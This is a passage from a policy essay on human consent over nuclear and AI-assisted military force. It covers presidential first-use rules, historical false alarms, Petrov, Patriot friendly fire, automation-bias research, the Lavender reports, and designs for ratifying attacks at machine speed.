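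Jackson and Morelli's model partly supports the Pentagon's objection. In the earlier example, a leader with a bias of 3 expects a net gain of 0.3 from war, so he refuses if the killing is worse for him than losing 0.3. But the same reluctance to kill would also stop an unbiased leader who owns 1 per cent of a country that expects to gain 6, because his share is only 0.06. Fisher's rule doesn't make a president's incentives match the public's, because it adds the same fixed amount of reluctance whether the strike would kill a thousand people or a hundred million.

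For first use, this extra reluctance may be worth accepting, since a president who refuses a justified strike usually has other options, while an unjustified launch cannot be undone. Retaliation is different, because an enemy might attack if it believed the president could not bring himself to respond. Fisher's rule, as he described it, covers both, so limiting it to first use would address much of the objection.

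The two sides also disagree about how distress affects judgement. The Pentagon officials assumed that a calm president decides best. Fisher thought that calm might itself distort judgement, because a president who has not faced a single death may not grasp what millions of deaths mean. The psychologist Paul Slovic's work on "psychic numbing" partly supports him, since people's concern often fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims. But horror might not correct this distortion. A president who had just killed an aide might be in shock, or might launch despite new information so that the death would not be for nothing. Fisher's proposal would also fail to restrain a president who could kill without distress.

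In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible nuclear strike. If a president's character is the danger, requiring someone else's consent is safer than relying on his conscience.

### Time, law and allies

A president considering first use in a conventional war usually has much longer to decide than one facing incoming missiles, who has less than ten minutes by the estimates Knight-Boyle cites. Stone quotes a senior State Department official who testified in 1973 that American nuclear forces in Europe could not plausibly be overrun within two days. Two days would be enough time for a committee to meet, and perhaps for Congress. Limiting the rule to first use also largely avoids the danger Knight-Boyle fears, that two-person control could leave the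 country unable to respond if the other official were dead or unreachable.

The hard case is pre-emption, when a president believes an enemy is about to launch. Stone would let him act alone if the expected attack was on the United States. He admits that a similar exemption for attacks on forces in Europe could become a loophole.

Opponents argue that the Constitution does not let Congress tell a commander-in-chief which weapons to use in a war. Supporters reply that Congress pays for the weapons and can attach conditions to the money. The Markey–Lieu bill relies on this power, so it probably has the firmest legal basis. Stone's committee would be harder to defend under the Chadha ruling, because a few legislators would act for all of Congress. Stone argues that the ruling concerned ordinary regulation, and that a nuclear decision cannot wait for ordinary procedure. Knight-Boyle doubts that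 the courts would accept a veto held by cabinet officers, and considers it undemocratic to let unelected officials overrule a president.

Trump kept fighting in Iran after both chambers of Congress told him to stop, and he might ignore a law on nuclear first use too. But a nuclear strike depends on a few officers acting within minutes, and a clear statute would give them a reason to refuse. If the president's lawyers told them the law was void, the officers would have to weigh that advice against the statute's text.

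Allies may object because the United States has long threatened first use to protect them from defeat in a conventional war. Whitlark (2019) urges caution before Congress legislates. In 1984, the Defense Department told Stone's federation that an extra procedure would probably weaken NATO's deterrence. Stone replied that NATO members themselves expect to be consulted on first use, so they could hardly complain if the president consulted Congress. The Markey–Lieu bill would still let the president retaliate for a confirmed nuclear strike on an ally, so the concern is mainly about conventional attacks.

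Secrecy is a more serious problem for a vote of the full Congress. A public debate would warn the enemy, and a nuclear-armed enemy might strike first. Stone's committee could meet in secret, or announce its consent as a final warning.

### If AI produced the options

All of these rules would still apply if software had written the list of possible strikes, because they govern the order to strike rather than the planning. The rules differ in what they add to the president's judgement.

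| Proposal | Who must agree | How much of the public's cost reaches the decision | If AI produced the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary and attorney general | Almost none, since they certify only that the order is genuine and legal | The legal opinion may rest on the software's casualty estimates |
| Line of succession | Vice president and speaker | Some, since both hold elected office and the president cannot dismiss them | They may see only the president's briefing |
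| Stone | Majority of about 12 legislators | Some, though most voters did not elect any of them | Members could question the planners in secret |
| Markey–Lieu | Majorities in both chambers | The most, since every state and district has a vote | A broad authorisation could cover strikes that software has yet to devise |
| Fisher | The president, by killing the volunteer | One death, felt directly | A false estimate could persuade him that the killing was justified |

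Even under the Markey–Lieu bill, Congress would give the population's losses full weight only if voters cared about them. Public enthusiasm could also push Congress towards first use, as it pushed the officials in Smetana and colleagues' experiment.

AI could also help a president avoid the consent requirement. Suppose software estimates a 90 per cent chance of an imminent nuclear attack on the United States. Under Stone's plan, the president could strike without asking the committee. Under Betts and Waxman's, that would depend on who decides whether "conditions of enemy attack" exist. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, the strictest of the three, a forecast would not be enough, because two officials must confirm that a strike has already happened.

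Faster planning would make the options harder to check. Military planners now prepare most options in advance, and lawyers review them. In a crisis, Strategic Command can quickly design a new strike with a few weapons, but a large one for new objectives would take too long, partly because lawyers still have to review it. AI might remove most of the planning delay and leave legal review as the slowest step, which a president in a hurry would want to shorten. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes testimony that the Pentagon is already increasing the number of nuclear options available to the president, though the quoted passage does not mention AI.

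NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* proposes that several departments review the policy and legal case for every pre-planned option, and that the defence secretary approve it. The reviewers could also check the software's casualty estimates against an independent source. An option that software writes during a crisis would not go through this review, so a consent rule could require that the ratifiers be told who had checked it and which alternatives the software had left out.

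## Does a person with minutes or seconds to decide still exercise judgment?

Knowing who checked a strike option helps a president only if he has time to act on the answer. Judgment also depends on the evidence available. In November 1979, American officers needed less than a minute to notice that a warning of a massive Soviet attack looked wrong, and they could compare it with what the sensors themselves showed. In March 2003, an American missile crew that also had about a minute shot down a British jet. It had little to go on except a symbol on its screen.

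### Which deadlines can people change?

A long-range missile takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack and before any enemy warhead lands. Officers must therefore detect the attack, assess it and brief the president within the flight time, and leave enough time for the launch. The launch takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing nuclear de-alerting debate towards maximizing presidential decision time*. This is why analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the president less than 10 minutes to decide.

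The table compares this deadline with others. The flight times for two types of Iraqi missile come from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides (2004). The cyber attack figures come from the security company CrowdStrike's "2025 Global Threat Report", which measured how long criminals took to spread beyond the first computer they entered. The drone figure comes from simple arithmetic.

| Situation | Time | What sets it |
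|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile from Russia | About 30 minutes | Physics |
| Missile from a submarine near the US coast | About 15 minutes | Physics, and the submarine's position |
| President's decision under launch on warning | Under 10 minutes | Policy, within a limit set by physics |
| Short-range Iraqi missile | 3 to 7 minutes | Physics |
| Drone at 150 km/h, detected 1 km away | 24 seconds | Physics, and the sensor's range |
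| Intruder spreading through a network (2024) | 48 minutes on average, 51 seconds at the fastest | The attacker's skill and the network's defences |
| Vote in Congress after Pearl Harbor | 1 day | Law and politics |
| Vote in Congress after 11 September 2001 | 3 days | Law and politics |
| Commons vote after the 2013 chemical attack in Syria | 8 days | Custom and politics |

The president's deadline is largely self-imposed. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress ordered, stresses that a president can always let the deadline pass. American submarines on patrol would very likely survive a first strike, and several administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch on warning. The pressure to fire quickly would be strong only if a huge attack seemed likely to destroy most of the arsenal, or if the president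 feared losing contact with his forces.

Chambers and colleagues would still keep the option, because an enemy who might hit empty silos has less reason to attack. They also describe the opposite error, in which a hurried president distrusts a correct warning and fails to prevent further strikes. They think a president is most likely to consider a prompt nuclear strike after an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The president would then have hours or days to decide, enough time to consult others, though battlefield reports might still be wrong.

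### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers found the mistake in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD. Officers at both noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no attack. Officers judged the warning false in under six minutes.

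Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, and his account may make events seem more orderly than they were. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that eight minutes after the warning, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, according to the archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

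*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructs the next major alarm. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway, because the rules at the time required an alert at any indication of an attack. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for a real attack. The cause was a faulty chip that was replacing zeros with 2s in a routine message.

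Some procedures continued after people had found the right answer. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. The Air Force later changed the alert rule so that, in most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater also collected figures that are more informative than either incident. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms reached the next stage, which brought in more senior people, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

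That record is reassuring about false alarms, but no real attack took place in those 18 months, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data.

The alarms also came when war seemed unlikely. Low tension made people sceptical of the 1979 warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks officials might have gone further during a crisis. Hart and Goldwater insisted the country had been nowhere near nuclear war, while the GAO, Congress's audit office, told legislators in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views can be reconciled,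 since a premature reaction could mean sending up bombers, which is still several steps from dropping a bomb.

Unelected duty officers and commanders caught these errors. When there is so little time, whoever is at the screen makes the first judgement. Even a good system for catching false alarms therefore does little to factor the public's losses into the decision.

### Petrov

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information than the Americans. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that he was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported five American missiles. The alarm came at a bad time, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month.

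Petrov reported a malfunction. RFE/RL gives his reasons: five missiles seemed too few for an American first strike, he didn't fully trust the newly installed system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* that he knew he had been right when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He put the odds at 50-50 and admitted that he had never been certain.

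Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war on his own probably exaggerate his role. The computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, at least three more levels of command would have assessed this one, and Soviet leaders were unlikely to launch on satellite data alone. Chatham House claims more modestly that a different report from Petrov could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to receive a launch order.

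If Petrov really thought the odds were even, his success is weak evidence of skill, since a coin toss would have given the right answer half the time. His reasons are better evidence, because he checked the warning against the radars and what he knew of American strategy. But one case cannot show what other officers would have done. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who had only military training, would have raised the alarm. If so, having a human present guaranteed little, because the outcome depended on who was on shift.

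### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or on its crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but it also shot down one British and one American jet, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two out of 11.

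In the British case, a person did make the decision. According to the inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The target was a Tornado returning to base.

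The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not to identify false alarms. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had only a limited link to headquarters and other units. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, studied Patriot's performance in the war. It concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had more say in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing had already recommended running Patriot manually and acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests. Manual control alone would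 not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down needed a better way to identify it.

The stakes also pushed crews towards firing. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that failing to shoot down a missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, firing saves more lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1 per cent. Even a crew that reasons carefully will therefore shoot down some friendly aircraft. A president facing an uncertain warning has much more reason to wait, because a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and the submarines could still retaliate later.

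### What experiments find about automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence, in their 1999 paper "Does automation bias decision-making?" Students in their experiment monitored a simulated flight. All of them had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

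Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to a human or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that short training courses might give officers just enough knowledge to become overconfident in AI.

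In "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants a rapid series of images and asked them to decide whether a target was an enemy. Participants then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. They often reversed their decision when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, with and without time pressure. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases the experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors worse. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in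 Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with a chatbot's help. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

A pathologist's own life is not at risk if she takes another minute, so these results may understate the effect of a military deadline. They suggest that more time and general training in AI are not enough by themselves. The aids in the older experiments were also much simpler than current models. Retired general Jack Shanahan argues that advanced models increase automation bias. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (Shanahan, 2026), he says the greatest nuclear risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, even if it has no authority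 over the weapons.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten.

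The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers may skip an examination that the rules require. Records of how long each review took and how many targets the officers rejected would help settle the question, but the military has not published such records.

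If the officers' account is accurate, an officer who approved 50 targets in a day spent less than 17 minutes on them in total, and about five were wrong. Checking the target's sex would have caught few of those errors, because a man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant would pass. Many of the targets were at home, according to Abraham's sources. They might have left during a longer review, but that is a much weaker reason for a 20-second limit than an incoming missile would be.

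### Can AI give people more time?

AI might also give leaders more time to decide by processing satellite and radar data faster, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes. Suppose that detecting an attack, assessing it and briefing the president takes 18 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight, and launching takes another two. The president then has ten minutes to decide. Software that cut the 18 minutes to nine would give him 19.

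Warning could also start earlier. Chambers and colleagues recommend getting better at spotting signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, so that advisers can develop options before any launch. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software to combine intelligence from many sources and find connections analysts might miss.

Better filtering would help too, because officers would waste less time on false alarms. If software had correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, only one or two would have needed a closer look. But the software might have let the November 1979 alarm through, because it came from a test scenario designed to look like an attack. Officers recognised it as false because the sensors showed nothing.

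Decision-makers may not get the minutes that software saves. Drinkall links military interest in AI decision aids to an influential doctrine that success often depends on observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy. A commander who believes this may use the extra minutes to strike sooner or hit more targets. At a 2026 defence summit in Singapore, senior officers from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China warned that AI was already speeding up battlefield decisions beyond people's ability to evaluate them, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

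The Federation of American Scientists (2025) points out that AI's supposed benefits for decision time and stability in nuclear command remain untested. Specialists said in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, so there may still be time to test these benefits before the software is widely used.

A convincing test would run the same warning exercises with and without the software, using both false alarms and simulated attacks. Researchers would record how many minutes the decision-maker had, how she used them, and how often she was right. Extra time would help little if her advisers spent it rechecking the same faulty data.

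### When is approval more than a formality?

The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem to matter most. The Gaza entries rely on Abraham's sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Preparation for errors | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warning officers, 1979–80 | Minutes | Direct feeds from sensors | Frequent false detections | No known penalty |
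| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Radars that showed no missiles | Knew the system was unreliable | Had orders to pass warnings on |
| Patriot crew, 2003 | About one minute | One electronic query, with no reply | No focus on false alarms | Could have held fire, but feared an attack on the battery |
| Israeli officers in Gaza | About 20 seconds | Little or none | Knew of a 10% error rate | Under pressure to find more targets |

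People caught the error in the two cases where they had a working source of information besides the machine's conclusion. Four famous cases are not enough to prove that the extra source made the difference, especially since the American officers and Petrov also had more time. But the Minab strike fits that explanation, because reviewers had time before the attack and apparently relied on an outdated record.

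How much time a person needs depends on what she has to check. A minute may be enough to compare two displays, but not to find out who lives in a house. If she only has time to reread the machine's output before the deadline, her approval is a formality, even if she is in control under the rules.

Training helps if it includes practice in rejecting wrong outputs. NORAD officers dealt with false detections nearly every day, whereas the Patriot crew's training had not focused on identifying them. The doctors' results suggest that learning how AI works is a poor substitute for such practice.

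The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished. If an officer expects punishment for a missed attack but none for a needless alarm, he is safest if he passes on every warning. Petrov was right, but a few days later he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

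## Which consent requirements can work at machine speed?

Even an officer with independent sensors, good training and the freedom to refuse needs perhaps a minute to judge a warning, and two automated forces could exchange many attacks in that time. Human consent can still restrain these forces if people give it before a clash, or if machines may defend freely but must wait for approval before they attack. Requiring machines to wait is wise only if the country can withstand the delay.

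Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he imagines thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another too fast for people to step in, and the fighting escalating beyond human control. He thinks combat on that scale may be several decades away. Machines already control one narrow part of war through the automatic modes that some air and missile defences have had since at least the 1980s.

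### The 2010 crash

Scharre models a flash war on a stock market crash. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on. This raised trading volume, which allowed the fund's program to sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes these traders passing some 27,000 contracts around in about 15 seconds.

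The price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

Sources disagree about how much high-frequency programs contributed to the crash. *Preventing a flash war* calls them its primary drivers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded from records of individual trades that the programs did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last orders at each price before slower traders could. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, also defended the fund, noting that it made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the steepest part of the fall. A flash war could likewise begin with an ordinary human order that machines then amplify.

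A five-second pause is too short for a person to study a market. CME Group says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, but many of those traders were presumably programs. An automatic stop can therefore break a loop without human judgment, but a human ratifier needs a much longer pause.

The stop also covered only one contract. Shares kept trading, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Regulators responded with wider halts. They began testing pauses for single shares in June 2010 and approved the "limit up-limit down" mechanism in May 2012, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Under the current rules, set out in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A fall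 of 7 or 13 per cent in the whole index usually stops the market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes it for the day.

### Why nobody can halt a war

A trading halt works because an exchange can stop every trader at once, but no institution can do that to two armies. Scharre pointed out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that regulators can force competitors to cooperate, while rival states would have to arrange it themselves. If a country halts only its own forces, its enemy may keep fighting.

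The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty requiring every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to a measure of escalation. The measure would be based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If it rose too fast, all sides' systems would pause or scale back their attacks but continue surveillance. The article concedes that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the trigger, but argues that the measure could include subtler aggression and that accepting a small defeat may be better than fighting a large war.

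A country about to lose territory may not agree. The two sides would also have to calculate the measure from the same data, and neither would want to reveal where its forces were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions, so a state could not rely on its rival's software to avoid such decisions.

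Markets also recover more easily. Investors buy shares that have fallen for no good reason, and an exchange can cancel absurd trades, whereas destroying an airfield provokes retaliation.

Physical war is also slower than the analogy suggests. Drones have to fly to their targets and armies need fuel and ammunition, whereas cyber conflict already moves at machine speed, as Rodriguez notes in her summary of her interview with Scharre. A literal flash war is therefore most plausible between computer networks. It could still start a slower war, for example if an automated cyber attack disabled a warning system and the other side took this for the start of an invasion.

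### When is waiting worth it?

A simple calculation shows what a consent rule has to achieve. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established military test. Let q be the chance that a warning is false, H the loss from escalating needlessly, and D the extra loss from delay if the warning is true. If waiting reveals the truth, it is worth it when

qH > (1 − q)D

Suppose q is 0.05, H is 1,000 and D is 20. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 50 and adds one of 19, so the country should wait even though the warning is probably true. If D were large enough, the country should not wait.

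| Extra loss from delay (D) | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss it avoids | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 50 | Wait |
| 20 | 19 | 50 | Wait |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | Wait, narrowly |
| 60 | 57 | 50 | Act |
| 100 | 95 | 50 | Act |

The break-even value of D is about 53. If every minute of delay adds 2 to D, the country can wait for about 26 minutes. That would be long enough for a duty officer, and possibly a small committee, to consent, but not for a parliament.

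The test assumes that the reviewer recognises every false warning. If she catches only 30 per cent of them, waiting avoids an expected loss of 15 instead of 50, which is too little to justify the delay when D is 20. She has to catch at least 38 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile. A review by someone who accepts nearly everything the software proposes is worse than no review, because it takes time and prevents little.

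Whoever applies the test must also count all of H. Suppose a leader feels the whole of D, because a lost fleet would end his career, but only a third of H, because most of the deaths would be other people's. He compares 17 with 19 and attacks, although the country as a whole would have waited.

### Does any delay lose?

The main argument against consent rules is that an enemy without them will act first. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States could respond if its rivals let machines make faster decisions, even if those decisions were bad. Scharre calls the result an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates to keep up and neither ends up safer.

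This claim assumes that D is always large, but D depends on what the first salvo destroys. It is large if the defender loses forces it cannot replace, and small if the defender's forces can survive and reply later, as submarines with nuclear missiles can. Fast decisions also gain little when the weapon is slow. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes 40 minutes to cover 100 km, so if a commander spends five minutes deciding whether to launch it, it arrives after 45 minutes instead of 40.

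The current Pentagon leadership puts great weight on speed. In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memo that aims to accelerate American dominance in military AI. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's judgment in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But that passage is mostly about how quickly the armed forces learn and adopt new systems. A military could install new software every month and still require consent before the software attacked anything.

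Fast adoption can also mean less testing. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 aircraft, whose developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Software tested this incompletely will probably give more false warnings, which raises q and strengthens the case for waiting.

The argument from speed is right about interception. Shooting down an incoming missile needlessly might waste one interceptor (H = 1), while waiting might mean losing a ship (D = 20). The defender should therefore fire at once, unless the target could be a friendly or civilian aircraft, which makes H much larger.

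### Five designs

The designs below differ in when people consent and what happens until they do. The times are rough estimates.

| Design | Time it needs | Cost information the ratifier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded prior authorisation | Days or weeks beforehand, none during the clash | Forecasts for a whole class of actions |
| Hold unless approved | Seconds to minutes for each action | Usually a target file, with little about wider costs |
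| Act now, stop unless ratified | None at first, then hours or days | Actual losses so far and the enemy's response |
| Legislative panel on call | Half an hour to several hours | Estimates of deaths, retaliation and expense that members can question |
| Free defence, consent at thresholds | None for defence, then as long as the chosen ratifier needs | An estimate of what crossing the threshold would add |

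### Bounded prior authorisation

The government drafts an order that names the permitted targets, area and weapons, the maximum number of attacks and an expiry date. A ratifier then examines the likely harm, including the harm in the worst plausible case, and consents or refuses. Engineers put the limits into a program that checks every action the AI proposes. During a clash, actions within the limits go ahead at once and all others wait. The consent ends on the expiry date, or earlier if the forces reach the maximum number of attacks.

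Hepworth and colleagues offer a military basis for this in "mission command", in which a commander sets the intent, roles and constraints and then monitors progress. Their paper is about commanders, but a legislature could ratify the same kind of document. They also find that machines meet some principles of mission command only in some contexts. A human subordinate can use initiative when an order no longer makes sense, but it is unclear how far a machine could.

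Wei and Shu want escalation triggers and approval thresholds in software that the state owns, not only in a supplier's prompts or hidden safety features, because a supplier can change those. An update may also alter a model's recommendations or its typical errors. This suggests that consent should lapse when the model changes, until testers have checked the new version.

A yearly expiry date would match the timetable for American policy on autonomous weapons, since, according to CSIS, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year. The Pentagon may also soon have an office that could keep a register of such authorisations, because it is preparing to set up a new command that Hegseth proposed in October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

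The danger is blanket consent. A government has an incentive to ask for broad wording, and a ratifier who cannot foresee the next crisis may grant it, as Congress did with the 2001 authorisation. Even a category that sounds narrow can include things nobody had in mind. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 by drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones were searching for fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone strayed from its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. A ratifier asked to approve "fuel canisters" as a target would have had to foresee that this could include canisters near a petrol station.

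### Hold unless approved

In the ordinary meaning of "human in the loop", the system detects a threat and sends a person a proposal with its evidence. The person checks the proposal against another source and approves or refuses it. If the person doesn't answer, the system takes no action. The authorisation layer in Wei and Shu's architecture works this way.

A human approval requirement can fail because there are too many requests, even if every officer is careful. If a swarm's software divides 200 proposals among ten officers over ten minutes, each officer has 30 seconds per proposal. Adding officers gives each one more time but makes it more likely that nobody sees the whole battle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions how meaningful human control is if AI shortens decision time so much that people need AI to keep up.

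An enemy can also jam the link between the ratifier and the weapons. This prevents the weapons from firing if silence counts as refusal, but if the software may fire once it loses contact, it removes the human from the decision, perhaps during the most dangerous part of a crisis. Wei and Shu accept that stopping when contact is lost may be safer, but call it brittle unless the system has a reduced mode to fall back on. A reasonable reduced mode would let cut-off weapons defend themselves and return home, but not begin new attacks.

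Governments can also drop the requirement very quickly. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A losing commander would be under great pressure to ask for a new policy. A weapon that physically needs a code from the ratifier would be harder to free from the requirement, but it would also be more vulnerable to jamming.

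### Act now, stop unless ratified

Under this requirement, the forces respond immediately while the system notifies the ratifier and starts a timer. If no valid approval arrives by the deadline, the weapons stop attacking, though they may still defend themselves. This resembles the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, except that software enforces the deadline, so it does not depend on the president's compliance. The Senate committee's draft defence act would require a way to stop each autonomous system, but not a timer.

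The ratifier has better information about losses than under any other design, because some have already occurred. But by then events have also changed the decision in ways the ratifier can't undo. The enemy may have retaliated by the deadline, and stopping under fire is very different from never starting. The public may also have rallied behind the leader. A legislature that would have refused the first attack could therefore sensibly approve later ones.

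A leader could also try to restart the timer by declaring each round of fighting a new operation, as the Trump administration did with Iran. A single timer should therefore cover all attacks on the same opponent, and nobody in the chain of command should be able to reset it.

A ratification deadline is most useful when it expires while the attack can still be stopped. If drones need 40 minutes to reach a target, for example, a 30-minute deadline gives the ratifier time to decide while they are in the air and can still turn back, with almost no delay to the attack. This does not work for missiles that nobody can recall, or for a cyber attack that does its damage within seconds.

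### A legislative panel on call

Jeremy Stone's proposed committee on nuclear first use could be adapted to conventional and cyber attacks. The legislature would choose perhaps 12 members from all the main parties, and its own staff would brief them regularly on likely crises. When the government wanted to attack, it would call them on a secure line and present its evidence, the alternatives and the expected costs. The attack would need seven votes and would wait if fewer than seven members answered.

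Such a panel is quick only if its members are easy to reach. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of answering within 15 minutes, at least seven will almost always answer in that time. If that chance falls to 50 per cent, seven or more will answer in only 39 per cent of cases. A cyber attack on the telephone network would also cut off many members at once, so the panel needs several kinds of connection and named deputies.

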